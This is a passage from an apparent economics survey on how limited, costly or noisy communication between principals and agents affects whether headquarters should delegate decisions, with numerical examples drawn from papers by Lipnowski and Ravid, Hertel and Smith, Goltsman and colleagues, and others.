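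The paper's solution for one class of decisions also puts the most likely facts first. Suppose there are five types of borrower, with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, and a different loan suits each. The right loan earns the bank 0.25 and the wrong one costs it 1, so its credit committee lends only if it is at least 80% sure of the type. The loan officer wants to make a loan and doesn't care which. With two grades, he uses one to recommend the loan for the most common type and the other to mean "reject", and the committee lends 37.5% of the time. With three grades it lends 62.5% of the time, and with four it always lends. The fourth grade increases lending more than the third because the officer no longer needs a grade that means "reject".

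The committee's expected gain is zero with two or three grades and 0.0625 with four. If the committee delegated, the officer could give every borrower the right loan, and the bank would earn 0.25 each time. He has no reason to do otherwise, but no strong reason to take care either. Delegation works well here and badly with the investors because the officer's wish to lend never conflicts with choosing the right loan, while the firm wants approval even for bad projects.

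### Shared codes and translators

Instead of delegating, a principal can invest in a better language. But codes work only if both sides know them, and Blume and Board (2013), in *Language Barriers*, showed that uncertainty about which words the other side can use or understand may badly impair communication even when interests agree. Crémer and colleagues describe a case from April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq and killed everyone aboard. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not, so the pilots saw no breach of orders in flying where the Air Force expected no American aircraft.

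A shared code makes each unit's language less precise. Suppose an engineer works with two salesmen who use different words for the same six problems. One salesman divides the problems into three pairs and the other into two groups of three, so the engineer has to learn five words, yet each salesman can describe a problem only roughly. If all three people learned the same five words, four of the problems could have a word each. Crémer and colleagues proved that in their model dialects like the salesmen's are never worthwhile, so units should either share a code completely or have entirely separate ones. They consider this result too strong as a description of real firms, where an engineer may be able to learn more words than a salesman.

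Whether units should share a code depends on how much they gain from working together. Suppose two units each have a salesman and an engineer, and each engineer can serve one client a day. Each salesman is equally likely to have two clients or none. If the units work apart, they serve a total of one client a day on average. If they can pass clients to each other, they serve 1.5.

There are three possible problems and two words. One problem accounts for 80% of cases in the first unit, a different one accounts for 80% in the second, and the remaining problems are equally likely. With its own code, an engineer searches 1.2 problems per client on average. With a shared code, he searches 1.55. The firm could also hire a translator for 0.065 a day, who passes clients between the units and describes them in the receiving engineer's own code. Each engineer's code can then suit the mix of clients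 he actually serves, and he searches 1.43 problems per client. If each client brings in revenue of 1, the firm's daily profits are:

| Cost of searching one problem | Separate codes | Shared code | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.580 | 0.686 | 0.683 |
| 0.45 | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.468 |
| 0.55 | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

The shared code is best when searching takes little effort, because vague words then do little harm. The translator can be worth the salary when searching takes moderate effort, and the units do better on their own when it takes a lot. Crémer and colleagues proved that this order holds generally, as long as the translator isn't too expensive.

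Leaving the units on their own is the closest thing in this model to delegation. Because nobody in the model is biased, the only drawback is the business the units lose by not cooperating. A real translator might be biased, and could then slant the reports he passes on.

A shared code doesn't necessarily move decisions to the top. In 1994 each Microsoft business unit had its own financial categories, and the company's eighteen personnel databases classified people differently. After headquarters imposed common categories, managers could read any unit's figures and act on them without waiting for someone to reconcile the numbers. This account comes from Robert Herbold, then the chief operating officer, who had an interest in calling the change a success.

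An outside researcher found similar evidence in a study of the B-2 bomber. Four companies designed the aircraft using a shared database and a strict technical vocabulary, which let their engineers work together directly and reduced the need for a single authority above them.

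## Reports that cover only a few of many issues

Better codes let the manager say more about each issue, but headquarters may have time to hear about only a few, so the manager can give exact figures on those and nothing on the rest. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, study this limit in a model where both parties agree on the ideal action and differ only in which mistakes they mind most. A decision has n parts, and the agent sends k numbers, with k smaller than n. Each number can have as many decimals as the agent likes, so the model does not limit vocabulary or bits. The principal must respond in fixed proportions, for example by raising each of two budgets by half the number she hears.

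### One figure for two budgets

Suppose an owner sets the budgets of two products and her manager knows both ideal budgets. Each varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of $1 million, and neither helps to predict the other. The owner cares mostly about product 1. If her budgets miss the ideal ones by e₁ and e₂ (in millions), her loss is

98e₁² + 2e₂².

Leaving both budgets at their usual levels gives her an average loss of 98 + 2 = 100, so she can gain at most 100 from the manager's knowledge.

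The manager thinks in totals and differences. His loss is

2(e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)²,

so he minds a wrong total twice as much as a wrong difference.

The owner has time for only one figure. Let x₁ and x₂ be the extra amounts that the two products need, which may be negative. Suppose the manager reports x₁ + x₂ and she splits it equally between the two budgets. His figure then affects only their total, and the difference between them stays at its usual level. He tells the truth because a false figure could only make the total wrong. Each budget is then off by half the difference between x₁ and x₂. This halves the owner's expected loss, a gain of 50. She also gains 50 if he reports x₁ − x₂ instead.

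The owner would rather hear x₁, which would gain her 98. But if she used the figure to set the budget for product 1 and left product 2's budget unchanged, the manager would report x₁ + x₂/3. When product 2 needs an extra $3 million and product 1 needs no extra money, he would ask for an extra $1 million for product 1, because this brings the total closer to what the division needs.

The owner would recognize this. If the ideal budgets are normally distributed, her best response is to raise product 1's budget by 0.9 of the reported figure and product 2's by 0.3 of it. The manager then slants the figure further and reports a multiple of x₁ + 0.6x₂. If they keep adjusting to each other, they end up with a report of the total. This happens from any starting point except an exact report of the difference, so the total seems the more likely of the two equilibria.

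### Why the agent's priorities set the agenda

Lipnowski and Ravid proved that an agent can credibly report only issues that it treats as separate from the ones it leaves out. The reported and omitted issues must be uncorrelated, and a mistake on one must not change how much the agent minds a mistake on the other. They call a division of the whole decision into such issues the agent's perspective. In every equilibrium, the agent in effect reports k issues from its perspective truthfully. The principal follows the report on those issues and keeps to the average on the rest.

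The principal's priorities do not affect the reports she receives. Once she can trust the figures, she does best to estimate each ideal budget as accurately as she can, and her estimates are the same whichever product she cares about. A new owner who cared only about product 2 would get the same reports from this manager.

Correlation matters because a report on one issue also affects what the principal does about others. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a school board decides on curriculum and staffing, with weights of 98 and 2. The head of the teachers' union knows the best decision on both but cares almost entirely about staffing. Suppose the best decisions have a correlation of 0.5. If the board believed her report on the curriculum, it would also change staffing by half the curriculum change she reported, so she would report a curriculum change twice as large as the staffing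 change she wanted.

She can report honestly on staffing, which gains the board 26.5 out of 100, mostly because of what it can infer about the curriculum. She can also report the part of the curriculum decision that staffing doesn't predict. The board can't infer anything about staffing from that figure, so she gains nothing by distorting it, and the board gains 73.5.

There are some summaries that even an agent with the same payoffs as the principal can't credibly report. Suppose the manager shares the owner's weights of 98 and 2, and the owner asks him for one average to apply to both budgets. He would report 0.98x₁ + 0.02x₂, because that serves him and the owner better than the true average. She would then do better to apply the figure almost entirely to product 1, so reporting the true average is not an equilibrium.

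In *Simple Communication*, Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) study this case, in which an expert with the same payoffs as the decision-maker must reduce several facts to one score. They find that with squared losses, every equilibrium score is either a weighted sum of the facts or a coarser version of such a sum. If the facts are normally distributed, only the best and worst possible weighted sums can be equilibria. For the owner and a manager who shares her weights, the best is a report on product 1 and the worst is a report on product 2.

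### Choosing a manager and how much to hear

Since the manager decides what the report can be about, the owner might want one who divides the problem as she does. The value to her of hearing about one of the manager's issues is

v = ρ₁r₁² + ρ₂r₂²,

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are her weights on the products and r₁² and r₂² are the shares of the variation in each product's ideal budget that the issue explains. The total explains half the variation in each, which gives 98/2 + 2/2 = 50. A manager who thinks product by product can report on product 1, which is worth 98 to her, or on product 2, which is worth 2.

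The values of the manager's two issues add up to 100, so a manager who can tell the owner more in the better equilibrium tells her less in the worse one. In ordinary cheap talk, the risk is an uninformative equilibrium, which delegation avoids, as Ilinov and colleagues point out. Here the parties may instead settle on an equilibrium in which they discuss a minor issue exactly and honestly.

If the owner and the manager adjust to each other as before, they end up discussing whichever issue he cares about more. With a manager who shares her weights, that is product 1, but with one who also thinks product by product and cares mostly about product 2, she would probably hear about product 2. She would then gain only 2, which is less than she would have gained with the manager who thinks in totals.

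When there are more than two issues, a manager with a different perspective can sometimes reduce the risk without lowering the owner's best outcome. Lipnowski and Ravid add a third product, to which both parties give a weight of 1,000. Either kind of manager can report on it, so the owner's best outcome with one figure is 1,000 with either. Her worst outcome is 50 with the manager who mixes the first two products and 2 with the one who separates them.

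The owner might also spend more attention to hear more. Suppose she chooses k in advance and each issue takes the same amount of attention. In the two-product example, her best choices are as follows, with her gain minus the attention she spends in brackets.

| Cost per issue | Manager who thinks in totals | Manager with her weights, best equilibrium | Manager with her weights, worst equilibrium |
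|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 issues (98) | 2 issues (98) | 2 issues (98) |
| 25 | 2 issues (50) | 1 issue (73) | 2 issues (50) |
| 60 | 0 issues (0) | 1 issue (38) | 0 issues (0) |
| 99 | 0 issues (0) | 0 issues (0) | 0 issues (0) |

If she expects the best equilibrium, she hears the most valuable issue first and stops when the next one is worth less than the attention it takes, so hearing only some of the issues can be best. If she expects the worst equilibrium, she hears the least valuable issue first, so each further issue is worth at least as much as the one before. She should then hear either every issue or none, depending on whether the average issue is worth the attention it takes. The average value is 50 for every manager, so her choice of manager doesn't matter in this case.

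A manager who shares her priorities can get less of her attention. At a cost of 25, she listens to the other manager on two issues and to him on only one, because she learns most of what she wants to know from his first figure.

### Delegating one budget or both

The owner can do better if she commits in advance to how she will use the manager's figure. She can announce a set of actions that vary in only k independent ways and let the manager choose any of them, which Lipnowski and Ravid call subspace delegation. With k = 1, she might fix product 2's budget at its usual level and let him set product 1's.

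He then chooses x₁ + x₂/3, the same slanted figure as before. The slant reduces the owner's gain by 98/9, or about 10.9, and ignoring product 2 reduces it by another 2, which leaves about 87.1, compared with 50 from either credible report. She has to commit to the rule, because once she saw his figure she would want to reduce product 1's budget slightly and raise product 2's. If he expected her to do that, he would slant the figure further. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that the principal gains from such a commitment for almost all combinations of priorities. By contrast, committing to a reporting rule only lets the agent pick its favorite equilibrium.

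The owner can improve on the simple rule that gains her 87.1. Suppose she lets the manager set product 1's budget but takes a third of any increase out of product 2's budget (and adds a third of any cut). Raising product 1's budget then does less to correct the total, and the one-third rate exactly cancels his reason to respond to product 2's needs, so he sets product 1's budget at its ideal level. Product 2's budget is worse than if she had left it alone, but she cares little about it, and her gain rises to about 97.8. No rule with k = 1 can gain her more than 98.

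If the manager sets both budgets, however, the owner gains the full 100. Both parties want the ideal budgets, and the manager knows what they are, so he chooses them. Their priorities differ only in how to trade one mistake against another, which doesn't matter here because he makes no mistakes. This example lets the manager set both budgets, whereas in Lipnowski and Ravid's comparison he faces the same limit of k issues whether he decides or reports.

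The owner has a reason to delegate here only because the manager's report is limited to one figure. If he could report two, she would learn both ideal budgets, gain 100 and have no reason to give up the decision. With one figure, she gains 50 more by delegating than by listening if the manager thinks in totals, but only 2 more if he shares her weights and reports on product 1. If delegating has a fixed cost of 10, she should therefore delegate to the manager whose priorities differ from hers and listen to the one whose priorities match.

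This holds only if the limit is on the owner's attention. Lipnowski and Ravid suggest that a firm may also be unable to stay flexible in many ways at once. If the firm can adjust only one budget, or can change the two budgets only in a fixed proportion, the manager faces that limit too. Full delegation is then impossible, and the owner can only choose which kind of flexibility to pay for.

### When the manager is also biased

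So far the manager has differed from the owner only in his priorities. Suppose he also wants each budget to be $0.1 million above its ideal level. He is now biased about the total, so he cannot credibly report its exact value, as in the standard example. He is still unbiased about the difference between the budgets, so he can report that honestly and the owner still gains 50.

If he wants an extra $0.1 million only for product 1, he is biased about both the total and the difference, and he can't credibly report either. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that an agent can report only issues on which it has no bias, and that most biased agents have no such issues.

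Delegation does much better. If the manager sets both budgets, the owner loses 98 × 0.01, or 0.98, from his extra $0.1 million for product 1, and she still gains about 99. If he inflates both budgets, she should delegate rather than rely on his report of the difference as long as his bias in each is below about $0.71 million. Below that level, she might also cap his spending. Frankel (2016) found in *Delegating Multiple Decisions* that when an agent has constant biases, the best rule may be a ceiling on a weighted average of its actions.

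Bias probably damages communication less than the model implies, because the model restricts the owner to responding to the manager's figure in fixed proportions. This rules out the vague reports that were still possible in the standard example. Without this restriction, a slightly biased manager could presumably give a rough but believable report of the total.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) ran a laboratory game with two senders whose interests conflicted overall with the receiver's, but who could each report truthfully on a different dimension of the facts. Receivers could get more information from two senders than from one, and limiting the available messages made it easier for the players to reach the informative equilibrium.

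### Less rigid ways of reading a report

Requiring fixed proportions matters even when nobody is biased, because without this requirement one number could in principle carry any amount of information. A manager could report budgets of $5.2 million and $7.1 million as 5721, taking a digit from each in turn. Since he and the owner want the same budgets, he would have no reason to misreport them. She would learn both exactly, and the case for delegating would disappear. A computer could decode such a figure at once, so the restriction is more realistic for a busy owner than for a computer.

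Lipnowski and Ravid show that if the facts are normally distributed, their equilibria exist even when the owner is free to respond however she likes. But other equilibria then exist too, such as the one with alternating digits. Bizzotto and Hancart find that an expert who could commit to a score would do better than in any equilibrium. With normally distributed facts, the best weighted sum is already an equilibrium, so any improvement has to come from a score that isn't a weighted sum.

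A more practical way around the limit is to let the manager choose the topic each time. In the model, the owner chooses the topic before she hears the figure, so the manager can't warn her that something else has become urgent. Suppose both parties weigh the two products equally, with a loss of e₁² + e₂², and the ideal budgets are normally distributed. If the manager always reports on product 1, the remaining loss is 1. If he reports on whichever product is further from its usual budget, and says which it is, the remaining loss falls to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The owner's gain from delegating falls by the same amount, so if delegating itself caused a loss of 0.5, it would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

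## Messages that cost effort or arrive with noise

Letting the manager choose the topic of his report helps only if he takes the trouble to write it. So far, messages have taken no effort to send and have always arrived intact. In practice, a manager can tick a box in a second, but a memo explaining why the plant needs more money may take him a day, and headquarters may misread or lose it.

When the agent shares the principal's aims, effort and noise only make reports worse, which strengthens the case for delegating. But if the agent is biased, effort and noise can also discourage exaggeration, so the principal may do better to keep the decision.

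### Effort when the aims agree

Hertel and Smith (2013), in *Not so cheap talk*, study a sender whose messages each take a different amount of effort. In their example, an academic adviser wants a student to succeed as much as the student does, but still leaves useful things unsaid because no single word conveys them and a fuller explanation takes work.

Suppose that in the standard example an unbiased agent has one free message, for facts below t, and one that costs it c, for facts above t. (The cost is in the same units as the losses.) The principal chooses t/2 on hearing the free message and (1 + t)/2 on hearing the costly one. At the dividing line the agent must be indifferent, so

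(t/2)² = ((1 − t)/2)² + c,

which gives t = 1/2 + 2c. If the line were at 1/2, an agent who saw a fact just above it would find the two messages almost equally accurate and would save itself the effort. The free message therefore covers more than half the facts, and the agent keeps the costly one for facts that the free one would describe badly. The principal's loss is 1/48 + c².

| Cost of the second message (c) | Facts covered by the free message | Principal's loss |
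|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0208 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.0233 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.0833 |

At a cost of 1/4, the agent stops using the second message. At lower costs, each loss in the table equals the loss from a strategic agent with two free messages and a bias of c. Hertel and Smith credit Sobel with pointing out that effort and conflict can damage communication in similar ways. But delegating to an unbiased agent causes the principal no loss, and here it also saves the agent the effort of writing.

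The agent also saves more effort than the two parties together would want. It weighs the effort against its own loss from a vague report and ignores the principal's equal loss. If it counted both losses, it would set the cutoff at 1/2 + c.

An honest agent with bias b may save effort in the same way. The principal should then delegate to it if b² is less than 1/48 + c². A cost of c = 0.1 raises the largest bias she should accept from 0.144 to 0.176.

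When more than two messages are available, their cost determines how many the agent uses. Suppose the first is free and each further one costs c more than the last. An unbiased agent uses two messages if c is below 0.25, three if it is below 0.043, four if it is below 0.0145 and five if it is below 0.0066. At c = 0.01, the four messages cover 36%, 30%, 23% and 11% of the facts, and the principal loses 0.0074. If all four were free, the principal would lose 0.0052.

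These figures assume that the principal takes any unexpected message to mean that the fact is 0. Without an assumption like this, the parties can settle on much worse ways of communicating. At the same cost of 0.01 per step, they could use only the free message and one that costs 0.24, which the agent would send for just 2% of facts. They would not use the 23 messages in between because those messages would have no agreed meaning.

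### What people did when words cost money

Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2011), in *Costly and discrete communication*, tested a version of this model on 48 students at Rutgers University in Camden. The agent saw a secret whole number between −3 and 3. It could send an empty message for free, "High" or "Low" for c points, or any two-word sequence of these for 2c points. The principal then guessed the number and earned 100 points minus 25 times the square of the error, but never less than zero. The agent earned the same amount minus the cost of its message, so it had no reason to mislead the principal.

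Each pair played 15 times at one cost. The students then changed partners, roles and costs until they had played at all four costs. The results below leave out the first four plays of each round, when the students were still learning.

| Cost per word | Empty message | One word | Two words | Principal's points, predicted and actual | Agent's points, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
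| 10 | 14% | 33% | 53% | 100 and 81 | 86 and 67 |
| 30 | 19% | 38% | 42% | 89 and 84 | 72 and 47 |
| 50 | 29% | 50% | 22% | 89 and 76 | 61 and 30 |
| 96 | 42% | 38% | 21% | 68 and 70 | 41 and −6 |

Agents used fewer words when words cost more, as the theory predicts, but they still used far more than was profitable. In the most informative equilibrium, nobody sends two words when each costs 30 points or more. At 96 points per word, two words cost 192 points and could earn an agent at most 100, yet about a fifth of messages had two words. The principals benefited from the extra words and did about as well as predicted at the highest cost, while the agents lost money on average.

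Principals also adjusted how they interpreted empty messages. At a cost of 10, they guessed 0 after 36 of the 37 empty messages. At a cost of 96, when an empty message could mean almost anything, they guessed 0 after 58 of 110. A statistical test in the 2010 draft by Duffy and colleagues confirms the pattern.

The students could not delegate. If the agents had made the guesses themselves, each party could have earned 100 points every time, a gain of 16 to 30 points for the principals and 33 to 106 for the agents. The agents bore most of the loss from communicating, so principals who looked only at their own points would have underestimated how much delegation was worth to the pair.

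### When a cost cancels exaggeration

For a biased agent, Hertel and Smith's condition for two neighboring messages is

(upper width)² − (lower width)² = 4b × (sum of the widths) + 4 × (cost of the lower message − cost of the upper message).

The bias makes the upper interval wider, as in ordinary cheap talk. If the upper message costs more, that makes the upper interval narrower. With one free message for low facts and one costing c for high facts, the dividing line is at

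t = 1/2 − 2(b − c),

and the principal's loss is 1/48 + (b − c)².

At a bias of 0.2, two free messages leave a loss of 0.0608. Hertel and Smith show that a message cost of 0.01 reduces this to 0.0569, and a cost of 0.02 reduces it to 0.0532. Their condition implies that the loss keeps falling until the cost equals the bias. At that point the cost offsets the bias, the line between the two messages is at 1/2, and the loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. Delegation without limits would leave a loss of 0.04, and delegation with the best ceiling would leave 0.029.

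Suppose an agent sees a fact of 0.45 and would like an action of 0.65. The principal chooses 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high". If both messages were free, the agent would say "high", because 0.75 is only 0.1 from its ideal. With the 0.2 cost of saying "high", the agent's loss from that message is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, compared with 0.16 from "low", so it says "low".

Headquarters could create such a cost by accepting a ticked box for a small budget but requiring a long written case for a large one. The cost doesn't have to match the bias exactly. At a bias of 0.2, the report beats unrestricted delegation if the cost of the long case to the manager is between about 0.06 and 0.34.

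When the bias is below 0.144, no cost makes a two-message report better than delegation, because even two equal intervals leave a loss of 1/48. But the principal can use K messages, each costing 2b/K more than the one below. A strategic agent then divides the facts into K equal intervals, just as an honest one would. At a bias of 0.05, six such messages leave a loss of 0.0023, slightly less than the 0.0025 from delegation. If the agent can spend any amount, it can spend 2bθ when the fact is θ, and the principal learns the fact exactly. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 that burning money in public could reveal the facts in this way.

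The loss depends on which message takes more effort. If the manager finds it harder to explain why his plant needs little than why it needs a lot, the cost adds to the bias, and the loss from two messages becomes 1/48 + (b + c)². The parties can end up in this arrangement even when a better one is possible. At a bias of 0.2 and a cost of 0.01, the agent uses the costly message for high facts in one equilibrium, with a loss of 0.0569, and for low facts in another, with a loss of 0.0649. If every message takes the same effort, the effort doesn't change what the principal learns, so a long form that all managers must fill in whatever they request only wastes their time.

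De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, tested whether biased agents would take on such costs voluntarily. They had 220 participants at the University of Amsterdam play a game like the standard example, with biases equivalent to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Agents could send a number for free and also give up some of their own points, which the principal could see.

Most agents preferred to exaggerate without giving up any points. They gave up points mainly when the bias was larger and the fact was in the top quarter of the range, where they could not inflate the number much further. Even then, they gave up much less than full revelation would require. But agents who gave up points exaggerated less, and principals discounted their messages less. A headquarters that wants the benefit of costly messages would probably have to impose the cost.

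### Who pays for the effort

The principal gains at the agent's expense. When the bias and the cost are both 0.2, the agent sends the costly message half the time, so its average message cost is 0.1. Its total loss is 0.161, compared with 0.101 when both messages are free and zero when it decides for itself.

A manager may not accept this without more pay. Suppose headquarters has to raise his salary by the average value of his effort. Its total loss is then 0.021 + 0.1 = 0.121, three times the 0.04 from delegation. For any bias and cost at which he uses both messages, the total is

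b² + 1/48 + c/2 − c².

This is more than b², the loss from delegation, for every level of effort up to 1/2. Higher levels can matter only if the bias is above 1/4, because an agent with a smaller bias would not put that much effort into a message. At those levels, delegation is still better than the report for biases between 1/4 and 0.289, and for larger biases headquarters would do better to decide without any report. So if headquarters must fully compensate the agent for the effort, it should never rely on this kind of message.

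The extra salary also has to be the same whatever the manager writes. If headquarters paid him for each long case, the payment would effectively offset the effort of writing it, and he would go back to exaggerating. The loss would return to 0.0608, plus the payments.

Headquarters benefits if the manager is not compensated for the effort of writing memos, perhaps because he has no better job to go to or because nobody counts the hours he spends on them. Counting those hours can reverse the decision whether to delegate, even if the plant and the manager's bias stay the same.

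### Messages that go missing

Noise can discourage exaggeration without requiring effort from anyone. In an example from Blume and colleagues, the bias is 0.1. If messages always arrive, the best report distinguishes two intervals, divided at 0.3, and the principal loses 0.0308. Blume and colleagues replace one message in 126 with a random one, but they note that the result is the same if messages disappear instead.

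Suppose the agent stays silent for facts below 0.04, says "middle" for facts between 0.04 and 0.32, and says "high" above that. When the principal hears nothing, there is an 84% chance that the fact is low and a 16% chance that a message has gone missing. The average fact is 0.02 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, so she chooses

0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.10.

An agent that sees 0.03 would like an action of 0.13. Silence leads to 0.10 and "middle" would lead to 0.18, so the agent stays silent. If messages always arrived, silence would lead to only 0.02, and the agent would say "middle". Because a message may have been lost, the principal responds to silence with a higher action, which removes the agent's temptation to exaggerate low facts. The parties can then use three intervals, which is impossible at this bias when messages always arrive.

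The principal's loss falls to 0.0300. With three intervals, the loss would be 0.0280 if every message arrived and she responded to each as if she knew its interval. Missing messages add about 0.0005, and her inability to tell a low fact from a missing message adds the other 0.0015.

Noise helps more when the agent's bias is larger. With a bias of 0.3, the agent cannot credibly say anything through a reliable channel, and the principal loses 0.0833. If about 13% of messages disappear, the agent can stay silent for facts below 0.133 and speak for the rest. The principal's loss then falls to 0.07, which is also less than the 0.09 she would lose by delegating without limits.

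Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, found the limit to what any such arrangement can achieve. They consider a neutral mediator who hears the agent in private and then recommends an action, which the principal is free to ignore. They proved that her loss cannot be less than

b(1 − b)/3.

They show that her loss equals this amount plus one third of the agent's loss when the fact is 0. The best arrangement therefore gives the agent exactly the action it wants when the fact is 0. In the example with a bias of 0.1, silence does this because it leads to an action of 0.10, so the small amount of noise that Blume and colleagues chose is enough to reach the limit.

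A mediator has to add some randomness to help, because the agent could pass on messages or leave parts out alone. If the bias is no more than 1/8, the two parties can add the randomness themselves in a two-round conversation that Krishna and Morgan devised. The agent first says whether the fact is above a certain level, and both parties exchange random messages that determine whether the agent will say more. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite conversation does as well as the best mediator.

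| Bias b | Free, reliable messages | Best mediator or noise | Delegation without limits | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0657 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The principal does better by delegating without limits than by relying on the best mediated report if b² is less than b(1 − b)/3, which is true for any bias b below 1/4. With reliable messages, she would delegate up to a bias of 0.289, so with the right amount of noise she also keeps the decision for biases between 1/4 and 0.289.

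Even this small change disappears if she can set a ceiling. With the best ceiling, delegation beats the best mediated report by b(1 − 2b)²/3, which is positive for every bias b below 1/2. Goltsman and colleagues also proved that no binding rule does better than this ceiling, even one that chooses actions at random.

A costly message can still do better than all of these, as it did at a bias of 0.2. Under a mediator or a ceiling, the agent can give up only a better action, but an agent who sends a costly message also gives up effort.

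An agent with no bias has no reason to exaggerate, so noise cannot help by discouraging exaggeration. Suppose a tenth of messages turn into random numbers. The agent can limit the damage by using only messages that an error would almost never produce, for example by adding a code word to each. The principal then knows when an error has occurred and loses 0.1/12, or 0.0083, on average. If an honest agent simply reports the fact as a number, she cannot tell a true report from a garbled one, and her loss is 0.0158. She should therefore delegate to an honest agent with a bias of up to 0.126 if it reports only the number, or up to 0.091 if it adds the code word. With perfect transmission, she would not delegate to an honest agent with even a slight bias.

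### When both sides have to work

In *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005), the sender chooses an effort x and the receiver an effort y, both between 0 and 1. The receiver understands the message completely with probability xy and otherwise learns nothing from it. Even a carefully written memo will probably not be understood if headquarters puts little effort into reading it.

Suppose a manager proposes a project that will earn headquarters 1 if it suits the company and lose it 1 if it doesn't. The manager gains 1 if the project goes ahead, whether or not it is suitable. He has technical information that would tell headquarters whether the project is suitable, but he can't judge that himself. Let α be the probability that the project is suitable, and let each side's cost of effort be one third of the effort cubed. If headquarters would reject the project unless it understood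 the manager's message, each side chooses an effort equal to α. At α = 0.49, headquarters understands the message 24% of the time.

Each side's effort depends on what it expects from the other. Headquarters would read less carefully if a suitable project earned it only 0.5. The manager would expect this and cut his own effort from 0.49 to 0.39, although he has as much to gain as before. The chance of understanding would fall to 12%. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if starting to communicate has a cost of its own, a small drop in either side's interest can end communication.

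Both sides also put in too little effort, because each ignores the benefit to the other. In the original example, efforts that maximized their joint gain would let headquarters understand the message 96% of the time. Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011), in *Communication and Influence*, modeled groups whose members can understand each other to different degrees, and found that people invest too little in both speaking and listening. When there are more than two people and the two activities cost the same, the shortfall is worse for speaking, because a speaker benefits only if the listener acts on what he hears.

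Closer aims can make the principal worse off in this setting. At α = 0.49, headquarters gains 0.078 on average after subtracting its own effort. At α = 0.51, it would approve the project even without understanding it. An explanation could then only lead it to reject the project, so the manager stops explaining, and headquarters approves without one for an average gain of 0.02. Dewatripont and Tirole describe such a manager as having real authority. Headquarters keeps the formal right to decide, but delegating that right would not change the outcome.

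The result changes if headquarters has to understand the project to carry it out. The manager then has to explain it however promising it looks, and headquarters gains 2α³/3. If he could also carry it out himself, which the original model does not allow, delegation would earn headquarters 2α − 1 on average, which is more than 2α³/3 once α exceeds about 0.56. At α = 0.6, headquarters gains 0.2 by delegating and 0.144 by working to understand the manager's explanation.

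### Which costs favor delegation

A cost of sending messages favors delegation if the principal bears it, directly or through the agent's pay, or if it falls on an agent who shares her goals. It favors keeping the decision if the agent bears it and it rises with the size of the request. Optimally chosen noise in the messages also favors keeping the decision when the agent's bias is above 1/4, but only if the principal can't set a ceiling on what the agent may choose.

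Many message costs fall on both parties. Suppose the bias is 0.2, and a written case for a large budget costs the manager 0.2 to write and takes headquarters some effort to read. Headquarters receives such a case half the time. Before reading costs, relying on these written cases gives it an average advantage of 0.019 over unrestricted delegation. If reading each case costs headquarters more than 0.038, about a fifth of the manager's writing cost, it should let him decide.

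In this model, the memo discourages exaggeration because it is tiresome to write, whatever it contains. Headquarters still needs to read it, because a manager who knew that nobody read his memos could fill them with old text with almost no effort, and they would no longer discourage him from asking for too much.

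## Limited messages when the principal can pay for results

Requiring an agent to write a tedious memo is a wasteful way to discourage exaggeration. If headquarters can measure what the agent delivers, it can instead sign a contract that ties the agent's pay to results. But if the contract is binding, the revelation principle seems to imply that headquarters has no reason to delegate.

### How the center can copy delegation

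Suppose headquarters buys parts from a supplier whose unit cost, θ, is equally likely to be any value between $1 and $2. Only the supplier knows θ. The first part is worth $5 to headquarters, and the value of an additional part falls by $1 for every thousand it buys, so q thousand parts are worth 5q − q²/2 thousand dollars.

If headquarters could see θ, it would cover the supplier's costs and buy 5 − θ thousand parts. Since it can't, a supplier with a cost of $1.20 could claim a cost of $1.50 and keep the difference. To prevent this, headquarters has to leave low-cost suppliers a profit, and the more it buys from high-cost suppliers, the larger that profit must be. An extra part from a supplier with cost θ therefore costs headquarters more than θ, and in this example the total is 2θ − 1, which economists call the virtual cost. Headquarters does best to buy until a further part is worth only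 its virtual cost, so it buys 6 − 2θ thousand parts.

Headquarters can get this quantity by delegating the choice to the supplier and paying 3q − q²/4 − 1 thousand dollars for q thousand parts. An extra part then earns the supplier 3 − q/2 dollars, so a supplier with a cost of $1.20 per part stops at 3,600 parts, as headquarters wants.

Headquarters could also ask the supplier for its exact cost, order the quantity the supplier would have chosen under delegation, and pay the same amount. The supplier has no reason to lie, because a false report would get it a quantity and payment it could have chosen under delegation but didn't. Headquarters earns $4,667 on average either way.

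The revelation principle generalizes this example. A center can ask agents for everything they know, make whatever decisions they would have made themselves, and pay them the same amounts. Delegation can therefore match central control but never beat it, however large the agents' biases are. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, notes that the principle assumes that communication, information processing and complicated contracts cost nothing, that agents do not collude, and that the center can bind itself in advance.

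Mookherjee compares the principle to a claim from the 1930s, when Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a socialist planner could reproduce the good incentives of a market. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that a planner could never collect the necessary knowledge. Someone on the spot may know of an idle machine or a half-empty ship, but statistics omit such facts because they combine things that differ in location or quality. The planner therefore has to leave these decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know that it costs more, but not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

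### What a two-message report leaves out

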